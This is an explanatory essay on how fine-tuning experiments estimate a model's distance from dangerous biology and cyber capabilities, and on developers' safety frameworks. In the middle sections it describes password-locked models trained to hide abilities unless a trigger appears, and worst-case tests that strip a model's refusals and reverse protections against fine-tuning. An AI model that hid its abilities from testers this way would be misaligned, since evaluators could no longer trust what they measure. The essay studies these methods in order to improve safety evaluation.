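Rosati and colleagues' theory starts from curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots and makes the loss worse, so training needs smaller steps, and more of them. The number of steps grows with the square of the curvature in a standard worst-case bound, and with its square root in the most favourable case. They showed that a developer can raise a finished model's curvature almost without limit without changing its answers. In their tests, once the change was strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning failed at every setting they tried.

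They also proved that such protection can't provide security. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its data, someone who understands the safeguard can restore fast learning with only a linear increase in the model's size. In one experiment with a small model, undoing the strongest protection, which was meant to make training practically impossible, took about ten times as many parameters and raised the average time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

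Despite the proof, methods that slow learning could still keep a company from accidentally removing a safeguard when it fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose, since the company has no reason to undo the protection. But these methods can't yet single out hazardous subjects, so they slow down all fine-tuning.

Filtering instead slows learning by leaving the model without the information. Restoring fast learning wouldn't supply that information, so the theorem doesn't show that a filtered model is easy to restore. It also doesn't give a minimum amount of training needed to restore one.

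Rosati and colleagues trained one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models to above 60 percent on the proxy benchmark in about 126 steps, far fewer than 10,000, but much of the gain probably came from learning how to answer the questions. They used the full benchmark, including the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. The filtered model started at 41 percent, below the 46 percent from always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent on the same test, so the filtered model ended above it. It is hard to believe that 126 steps taught the filtered model more of the subject than the unfiltered model had learned from all of its pretraining.

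The number of steps also varied a great deal with the training settings. With different settings, the same model reached only 48 percent after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other methods would probably work better than the ones they tried.

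## What has fine-tuning shown about how close models are to dangerous capabilities?

A successful fine-tuning run proves that fine-tuning can bring a model to a dangerous level of capability, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that it can't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar point about safety testing in general. The worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and no established method can estimate the worst case with high confidence.

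A lower bound is more useful if we know how much the method tends to miss. To find out, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Few such models occur naturally, so researchers make their own.

### Models locked with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. For example, a locked model might write expert recipes when the prompt includes "saffron" and clumsy ones when it doesn't. The researchers can use the password to see how good the hidden recipes are, then fine-tune the model without the password and measure how much of that quality returns.

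They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt that asks for a professional translation from French is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and followed these steps:

1. Produce a set of strong answers to a task, usually by fine-tuning the model to do the task as well as it can.
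2. Produce a set of weak answers with another model, usually one with about a billion parameters.
3. Train the original model to give the strong answers when the password is present and the weak ones when it is absent.
4. Fine-tune this locked model on new problems, without the password.
5. Compare its score with the score it gets when the prompt includes the password.

The tasks were writing short programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The first three require long answers, and fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using four. Recovery on MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this may be because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a long one and is easier to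 memorise.

In principle, a locked model only has to learn which of two ways of answering to use, and one long example can be enough to teach it that. But if distance were measured by the number of examples needed, the hidden knowledge tested by MMLU would look a hundred times further away than the hidden programming skill, although the model already had both.

### Unlocking one subject by training on another

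A tester may have good demonstrations for only some of the subjects in which a model hides its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single subject and testing them on the others. In mathematics, training on one group of topics or one level of difficulty completely restored performance on the rest. Recovery also spread between programming and mathematics in a model that hid its ability in both, and could do so even when each had its own password. On MMLU, recovery varied by subject.

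The result for separate passwords is weaker than it looks, because those locks worked less well even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also wasn't very effective at recovering locked capabilities when the demonstrations came from a subject that had not been part of the locking.

This complicates the comparison the company with the biology model wants to make. Suppose a model hides its ability in both gardening and chess, and someone fine-tunes it on good gardening answers. Its chess score might jump even though the training taught it nothing about chess. A jump in a dangerous capability after benign training could have the same cause. To rule this out, a developer would need to bring out hidden abilities both before and after the training.

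### Where fine-tuning fell short

Fine-tuning recovered less of the hidden capability when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations. Anthropic, for example, had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a model is better than anyone who can write demonstrations for it, training it to imitate them may only bring its performance up to the demonstrator's level.

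Good demonstrations can also fail if the model has trouble imitating them. Fine-tuning on reference explanations of mistakes in code left a locked model far below its hidden level of performance on that task. The gap nearly disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned from.

When no good demonstrations exist but a program can check answers, a tester can use reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, but it worked badly in mathematics, where the model had learned to give weak answers that were almost never right.

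Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. In one version of the experiment, the model made 640 attempts per round and trained on the best 64. If one attempt in ten is correct, a round gives about 64 correct solutions. If one in 10,000 is correct, most rounds give none, and the model has nothing useful to learn from, even though a single demonstration might unlock the ability. A failed run of reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence that an ability is missing.

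### Are natural hidden abilities as easy to find?

The locks were added in a fairly short stage of fine-tuning at the end of training, which may make them unusually easy to undo. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. They locked some models from the beginning of training and others only afterwards. The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but that was still not much data.

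Other differences are harder to test. The strong answers that the locked models imitated usually came from a version trained specifically for the task, so the hidden ability was probably easier to elicit than one that a model picked up by accident in pretraining. The weak answers were also imitations of strong ones, which may have made reinforcement learning more effective than it would be in practice. Nobody had tried to make the locks resist fine-tuning.

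In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to reach. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built a new kind using circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. They then compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which both leave the weights unchanged. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it answers.

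On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed on both. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining methods helps. They recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester has the access, since a tester who could only send prompts would have concluded that the circuit-broken models couldn't program.

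These experiments support using fine-tuning to find abilities a model already has, at least when good demonstrations are available. They don't show how well fine-tuning estimates the distance to an ability a model lacks, because the models already had every ability tested.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what a model can do after someone retrains it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore used worst-case fine-tuning, deliberately training the model toward dangerous capabilities to estimate the highest level a misuser could reach.

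They imagined a misuser who had technical skill, good equipment and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. For comparison, the longest fine-tuning test in O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtered models cost about 50 dollars.

The researchers first reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They compared it mainly with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in both areas. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

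| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the released model | Total on one test | None |
| Benefit from web browsing | Large | Very small |
| Change after fine-tuning | Large on many tests | Slight, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 on OpenAI's tests | Worse on three of four | No better on any |

### Why the biology scores rose

Removing refusals and adding browsing produced most of the improvement in biology, so the total improvement can be misleading. Suppose a cookery assistant declines questions about geography. Removing its refusals could raise its geography score without teaching it any geography.

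| Version of the assistant | Score on a geography quiz |
|---|---|
| As released | 0% |
| Refusals removed | 60% |
| Refusals removed, with web search | 75% |
| The same, after training on geography | 78% |

The score rises by 78 points, but only 3 of them come from learning geography. A developer should use the final score of 78 percent to estimate what a misuser could get out of the assistant, and the 3-point gain in the last step to estimate how much the training taught it.

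On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts, who scored only about 20 percent. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had aimed some of the training at that weakness.

Whether fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below o3 depends on which tests one counts. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher than another developer's open-weight model, DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues didn't put the rival models through the same fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstates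 gpt-oss's lead.

### Why the cyber scores barely moved

Fine-tuning improved the model's performance in biology but not in cybersecurity. The released model never refused the cyber tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 percent.

Many of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden string by breaking into a deliberately flawed program. On those meant for professionals, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original, but the difference could have been due to chance. The hardest tests were simulated networks that took many steps to break into, and no model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the model's results, but none added more than four percentage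 points.

Most of the failures were in general agentic skills and had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in such skills, and Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on cyber tasks added little.

This is almost the opposite of what happened with filtered models, where training on a small amount of text about the missing subject restored their knowledge of it. Those models lacked knowledge, which direct training can supply quickly. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss seems to have lacked a skill that it also needed for everything else, so direct training didn't speed up its progress much.

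The result also depended on the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues extended the trend in their data and estimated that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges if it could try each one 367 times. Someone working on a private copy of a program might be able to make that many failed attempts, but an intruder in a live system would probably be noticed. How close the model is to being dangerous therefore depends partly on what someone uses it for.

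### Half the biology data

OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini, a similar model. The two did about equally well on general tests, so if the cut had weakened gpt-oss at biology, o4-mini should have been better at it. After removing refusals from both models, Wallace and colleagues found no clear advantage for o4-mini in biology.

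Halving a collection of texts may remove very few facts, since most facts appear more than once. If ten gardening books all explain when to prune roses, and each has an even chance of staying in the collection, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024. A filter that removes nearly everything on a subject is a much stronger intervention, so this finding doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' results. The finding also comes from comparing just two models, which differed in other ways.

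### What the test measured

Worst-case fine-tuning of this kind measures the score a model reaches after a fixed amount of training, not how much more training it would need to reach a target. Suppose a model starts at 40 percent on a chess quiz, the goal is 80, and a very large amount of training brings it to 55. We learn that this training wasn't enough, but not whether reaching 80 would take twice as much or a thousand times as much, or whether another method would have got there with less.

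Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data were fairly small and didn't cover all the necessary skills, and the tools they gave the model were simple. Most of their tests were also harmless proxies for steps they consider important bottlenecks. They concluded that releasing the model would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. But they warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

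### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method, including METR, which evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but the table in METR's account adds up to eight.

The review was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft.

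Some of the recommendations improved the measurements. An early version of the test on laboratory protocols had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR also asked OpenAI to distinguish refusals from failures due to lack of ability. In response, OpenAI published results for a version of the model with its refusals removed but no further training.

OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for rating a model "High" in biology, but it didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3. METR notes that o3 was close to the "High" threshold and had already passed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. A model slightly below o3 might therefore be just short of the threshold, but outsiders can't measure the gap.

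METR also mentions a case that OpenAI's assumptions left out and that OpenAI did not ask it to consider. A biology start-up with more resources than the imagined misuser might retrain the model on a large scale for its own work and then release the new weights. This could accidentally raise the model's dangerous capabilities, and others could build on the result.

### Dangerous ability as a by-product

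Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous abilities could come from fine-tuning aimed at harm, or as a by-product of fine-tuning for benign abilities such as general science. They didn't test the second route separately, so their results don't show how much dangerous ability benign training alone could produce. In January 2026, researchers reported that harmless training data raised models' scores on a harmful task more when it came from fields closer to that task.

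The gpt-oss scores are now out of date. At the time, Wallace and colleagues described every model they had evaluated as meaningfully below "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI first rated a model "High" in that area in February 2026. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out "Critical", the next level up, for its forthcoming model Astra.

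It confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). "Critical" means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Anthropic's models improved just as abruptly. In one test described by Carlini and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of known browser flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

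### Did developers train the cyber ability directly?

OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity, to identify software vulnerabilities, SecurityBrief Asia reported. OpenAI announced Astra's advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding together, but did not say in its August and September announcements whether it had trained for both.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview gained the ability through general improvements. But the essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) argues that Anthropic probably trained the model on cyberattacks with reinforcement learning, since success at them is easy to check. This is an outsider's suspicion, and the essay offers no direct evidence for it.

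Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a better test because the company avoided training it on cyber tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model still improved substantially on these tasks as it became more capable in general. It came close to Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest cyber model, at finding vulnerabilities, but remained far behind at turning them into working attacks.

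So two parts of the same dangerous capability can lie at different distances from ordinary programming. This is plausible, since programmers look for mistakes in code every day but rarely have a reason to exploit one. A developer who tested only one part could misjudge how close a model is to the whole capability.

But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, so the larger gap in exploitation could come from a difference in general ability, cyber training or something else. The gap in present scores also doesn't show how much fine-tuning Opus 5 would need to close it. In the Portuguese example, model B started with a low score, but a hundred examples were enough.

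Opus 5 may still have learned from related material, even though its training avoided cyber tasks. Ordinary training on code includes finding and fixing bugs, and Anthropic decides what counts as programming and what counts as cybersecurity. In the filtering experiments, by contrast, researchers deliberately removed a subject and checked what remained. In the system card for Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic says only that any cyber skill "likely" reflects general gains. It said much the same in June about Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model.

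No developer has published a controlled experiment that compares models this large trained the same way except for cyber tasks. But the 2026 statements are fairly strong evidence that a model can gain dangerous cyber abilities without targeted training, because Anthropic was trying to avoid those abilities in Opus 5 and had little reason to exaggerate the result. The statements are weak evidence about how much any particular kind of benign training contributed.

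Training aimed at cybersecurity had barely improved gpt-oss at it, which would have suggested that the capability was far away. About a year later, newer models were much better at cybersecurity because of larger gains in general skill. Nobody gave gpt-oss the same general training, so the newer models don't prove that its missing agentic skill was the only obstacle. But they fit with Wallace and colleagues' description of its failures, and they show why a small gain from targeted fine-tuning shouldn't reassure a developer about its next general model.

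While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, ITPro reported. The model was less capable than Mythos Preview, but the two differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the efforts worked.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. There is no distance in ability between them, so protection depends entirely on the safeguards and on keeping the weights private.

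### Biology in 2026

Developers have published less about where their models' biology abilities come from. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed models, as "High" in biology. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons, but not those relevant to new ones.

Opus 5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on all of Anthropic's life-science tests, by 10.2 percentage points in one case. Anthropic kept the same level of protection for chemical and biological risks, so the gain in ordinary science was not enough to move the model into a more dangerous category. But the categories are broad, and a model could move much of the way towards the next one without its rating changing.

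Anthropic expects the most serious biology risks to come from long research tasks that a model does on its own, and it reports that Opus 5 still has important limitations with such tasks. The biology tests of gpt-oss were question-answering tests, so even a model that did very well on them might be far from able to do such research. The cyber results suggest that general agentic training could shorten that distance without any additional biology training.

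## How far can a safety decision rest on these measures?

A measure of how closely two capabilities are related could help a developer decide whether to test a model again after benign training, whether to release its weights, and how large a margin to leave below a dangerous level of capability. Releasing weights requires more evidence than running another test, because an unnecessary test wastes some time and money, but nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

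Large developers publish their rules for such decisions in safety frameworks. A framework typically sets thresholds of dangerous capability and lists the safeguards a model must have when it reaches each one.

### Testing again after benign training

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to deploy externally. It also tests an updated model, or a new way of using an old one, if either could plausibly cross a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. Releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can also trigger a new test.

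OpenAI is less strict about the models it fine-tunes itself. If it has already rated a model below "High", a fine-tuned version normally needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly.

This rule assumes that fine-tuning leaves a model close to where it started. That is probably true in most cases, but if the company doesn't test a fine-tuned model, it won't have the best evidence of an exception. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, although he was happy with the update overall.

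If fine-tuning data had a high task affinity with a dangerous capability, a developer could suspect that fine-tuning had increased that capability and test for it. But neither OpenAI's rules for measuring capabilities nor the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) use task affinity or task embeddings.

Anthropic has used other triggers. In October 2024 it began testing its models every six months instead of every three, to avoid rushed elicitation, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). With a fixed interval, nobody has to judge which training is risky, but a model can go through a lot of training between tests. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. That trigger is a general gain in capability, whatever the model trained on, so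 it would suit cases like the unplanned gain in Opus 5's cyber skills.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer partway through a run can test only the model it has so far and must forecast how the rest of the run will change it. Forecasts of how much data a model needs to learn a task have been least accurate when it needs little.

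### Similarity to models already assessed

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, a comparison that depends partly on benchmark scores (encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Models that are "similarly safe or safer" are also exempt from a duty to publish summaries (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

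In its recommendations for regulating the industry, Anthropic similarly suggests that a developer might provide one safety analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release.

These rules rely on closeness between models rather than between capabilities. Equal benchmark scores are also weak evidence that two models are equally far from a dangerous capability. In the Portuguese example, A and B would have looked about equally safe before the French training, although B needed only a tenth as many examples as A to reach the goal.

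The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that its rules on severe risks would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. In its review of gpt-oss, METR raised the case of a biology start-up that retrains an open-weight model. Such a start-up could easily fall outside that group.

### Releasing the weights

OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate the most that someone could get out of a model by misusing it. The company therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights. Its framework doesn't specify how much fine-tuning to do. OpenAI followed this approach with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported such tests before release.

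Developers of closed models face the same question if someone might steal the weights. Anthropic recommends that once a model can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with it. The argument has to cover stolen and modified weights, including fine-tuned ones.

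In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test each model both with and without its safeguards. If a model has dangerous capabilities without its safeguards, releasing its weights is clearly unsafe, even if the public version reliably refuses dangerous requests. If a model has no dangerous capabilities and also refuses dangerous requests, they consider it likely safe to release, though they note that tests give only a lower bound on the risk.

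Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turn this comparison into a number. They estimate what they call effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on a proxy benchmark × share of dangerous requests the model complies with

and define the safety gap as the increase in this product when someone removes the safeguards. The table gives an invented example.

| | Proxy accuracy | Compliance | Product |
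|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 60% | 5% | 0.03 |
| Safeguards removed | 58% | 90% | 0.52 |

The gap here is 0.49 and comes entirely from willingness, since accuracy fell slightly. In tests of two model families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap was wider in larger models. A developer that tested only the released versions would therefore underestimate larger models the most.

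The product is a rough measure. The benchmark has four options per question, so a model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would still score 0.25. The product also describes only what the model can do now and leaves out how much more training it would need.

How large that cost should be depends on who might try to misuse the model. A cost of a million dollars and a team of specialists would stop most people but not a government. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing potential misusers by six attributes, including their technical skill, money and time. Developers would write down these assumptions before running their tests, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Otherwise, a developer could see the measured cost first and then assume that misusers would have too few resources to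 meet it.

### How large a margin to leave

Raising a test score by ten points can take very different amounts of training. A developer who decides that 80 percent on some test is dangerous, and acts when a model reaches 70, therefore can't tell from the scores how much training separates the two. On a chess quiz, a model at 70 percent may need 50 more examples to reach 80, or 5,000, and a model at 40 percent may need fewer than 50.

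Anthropic's original policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to allow a sixfold increase in scale between testing a model and reaching a dangerous one. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

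The thresholds in the 2026 policy include no such number. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. The policy also changes what happens when a model crosses one. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

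OpenAI bases its margin on uncertainty. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how it meets Californian and European rules, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It did so again with Astra in August 2026 and confirmed the rating in September.

The EU code requires a more explicit calculation. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies must quantify their safety margin and account for the limitations of their evaluations and the chance that someone will get around the safeguards. They must also consider forecasts of progress in algorithms. Measurements of how much more training a capability would take could be one input, but their error would need its own margin.

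### What a fine-tuning run can prove

Training runs can put an upper bound on the distance but not a lower one. If a run reaches a set score with 600 examples, the minimum is at most 600. If a run falls short after 5,000, better data or a better method might still reach the score with 100. OpenAI recognizes the same limit when it treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability.

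Comparing a successful run before benign training with one after it can mislead, because each run gives only an upper bound on the number of examples needed. Suppose a company's best attempt needed 1,000 examples before biology training and 400 after it. The true minimum might have been 200 before and 300 after, in which case the training moved the capability slightly further away even though the measured number fell. The company can avoid part of this problem by using the same data and method both times. It would then know how much the training changed the number of examples that method needs, though a misuser might have a better method. A similar drop across several very different methods would be stronger evidence that the training brought the capability closer.

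A failed run is some evidence that a capability is not close, and its strength depends on how often the method succeeds when the capability is close. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a capability is within 1,000 examples. A failed run lowers that chance to about 2 percent if the method would succeed in 90 percent of such cases, but only to about 11 percent if it would succeed in half of them. The best evidence about these success rates comes from password-locked models and may not apply to abilities that fine-tuning has to teach.

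The machine learning professor David Krueger took a stricter view before the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. According to Zhang, he argued that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that we shouldn't expect any amount of investment to solve this soon. OpenAI is a little more optimistic and holds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold. Both can be right, since a model that fails at the basics of a subject is very unlikely to be an expert in it. This reassurance disappears as models improve. Also in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction.

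Similarity measures usually prove less than a training run does. Even if two tasks have nearly identical embeddings, that doesn't limit how much training it could take to get from one to the other. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner's bound, which is based on the tasks' labels, is an exception, but it too works in only one direction.

### Proxy benchmarks and outside help

To measure a dangerous capability directly, a developer would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and think that publishing one could be a serious security risk. A developer who uses a proxy instead measures the distance to a good proxy score, which may differ from the distance to the dangerous capability itself. For example, training on quizzes about cheese could bring a model close to a perfect quiz score without bringing it much closer to being able to make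 cheese.

Proxies are more useful for ruling a capability out than for showing that a model has it. If nobody can make good cheese without knowing the quiz answers, a model that does badly on the quiz can't make good cheese yet. OpenAI relies on this asymmetry. It sets score levels on automated proxy tests in advance, and a model that stays below them may need no further study. A model that exceeds them gets closer examination, which can include expert testing and laboratory studies by outside evaluators, because a high proxy score doesn't establish that the model has reached the capability threshold. This reasoning applies only to what a model can do now, not to how much more training it would need to gain the capability.

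A model can also get knowledge from its tools or its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included the right passage, so a measurement without tools can overestimate the distance to a capability. Measuring the model together with the tools people will use, as OpenAI aims to do, can reduce this error. How much a search tool makes up for missing knowledge on long tasks is less clear. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and models may be similar, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models.

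### Affinities that change with the model

Training methods, model size and starting point all affected transfer in the experiments described earlier, so an affinity measured on last year's model may not hold for the next one. Casper and colleagues point out that results also depend on the training settings and on how testers elicit a capability, and that researchers report how much this takes in different units, such as tokens, steps, computation or effort. These differences make it hard to compare results from different groups. Most studies also consider only fine-tuning, although people can alter a model's weights in other ways.

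A developer can reasonably argue that it needs only a current table of affinities for its own model, not a universal one. But affinity was attractive because it saved work, and having to keep the table current means it saves less. Some findings may carry over more easily than others, as the general usefulness of tasks seemed to do in the experiment with 309 tasks.

### Harm requires several abilities

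Running a bakery takes recipes, bookkeeping and timing. A model that is close to knowing every recipe may still be far from running a bakery if it can't keep accounts. But if it already knows the recipes and can keep accounts, a course on scheduling trains may teach it the timing it still needs. A measure based on how similar the subjects are would probably not show this, because scheduling trains has little in common with baking.

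A measure of a single ability can overestimate the danger or miss it. The gpt-oss cyber tests are an example, since the skills the model lacked were mostly general.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) reported how three parts of chemical and biological risk vary across 12 commercial models. Knowledge is how well a model answers hazardous multiple-choice questions. Defence is how well the public service holds up when someone keeps pressing it for forbidden help. Harm is how usable the content is when the model complies. Defence depends on the model's willingness to help and on filters, so it isn't part of the model's capability, meaning what it can do.

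Knowledge, defence and harm were only weakly to moderately related, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.56. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in defence, and models with strong defence didn't necessarily give less usable answers when that defence failed. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, defence improved in some but not others, and harm stayed within a band of about 9 points on a 100-point scale.

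A developer therefore shouldn't use a rise in knowledge after biology training as a stand-in for the whole risk. The evidence that the dimensions are separate is only suggestive, though, because the study covered 12 models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to 0.86. Jin and colleagues don't present the correlations as a test of statistical independence. The harm scores came from a language model that rated answers about 18 points higher than human experts did, so the scores are better for ranking models than for judging absolute risk. The study also left out long autonomous work.

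### Two hundred training runs

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company does 200 benign training runs, and 4 of them leave a model close to a dangerous capability. The company has a screen based on task relatedness that takes little compute. It catches 75 percent of such runs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to danger | 3 | 1 | 4 |
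| Not close | about 20 | about 176 | 196 |
| Total | about 23 | about 177 | 200 |

The screen flags 3 of the 4 dangerous runs and about 20 harmless ones. Most flags are wrong because harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1. A flagged run has a 13 percent chance of being dangerous, so a flag alone would be a poor reason to abandon a model.

The screen would still be very useful for deciding what to test first. If the company can run only 23 full tests and picks the runs at random, it will find about 0.5 dangerous runs on average. If it tests the flagged runs instead, it will find three.

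The measure would be much less useful for declaring a model safe. An unflagged run has a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 2 percent before screening. That may be low enough to postpone testing a model the company keeps on its own servers, but it is too high for releasing weights when the possible harm is catastrophic. A company that did 200 runs a year and released every unflagged model would release about one dangerous model a year.

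The screen also has to work better than simpler rules. A company might do just as well by testing the models that improved most in general ability, or those trained on the most data, since dataset size predicted transfer well in some of the BERT experiments.

Nobody has measured the numbers in this example for real models. If the screen caught 3 of 4 dangerous runs, its true catch rate could be from about 19 to 99 percent. To get even that estimate, the company would have to fully test all 200 runs, including those the screen passed. Harmless stand-ins such as medicine could provide many more cases, but the screen might catch a larger or smaller share of them than of real dangers.

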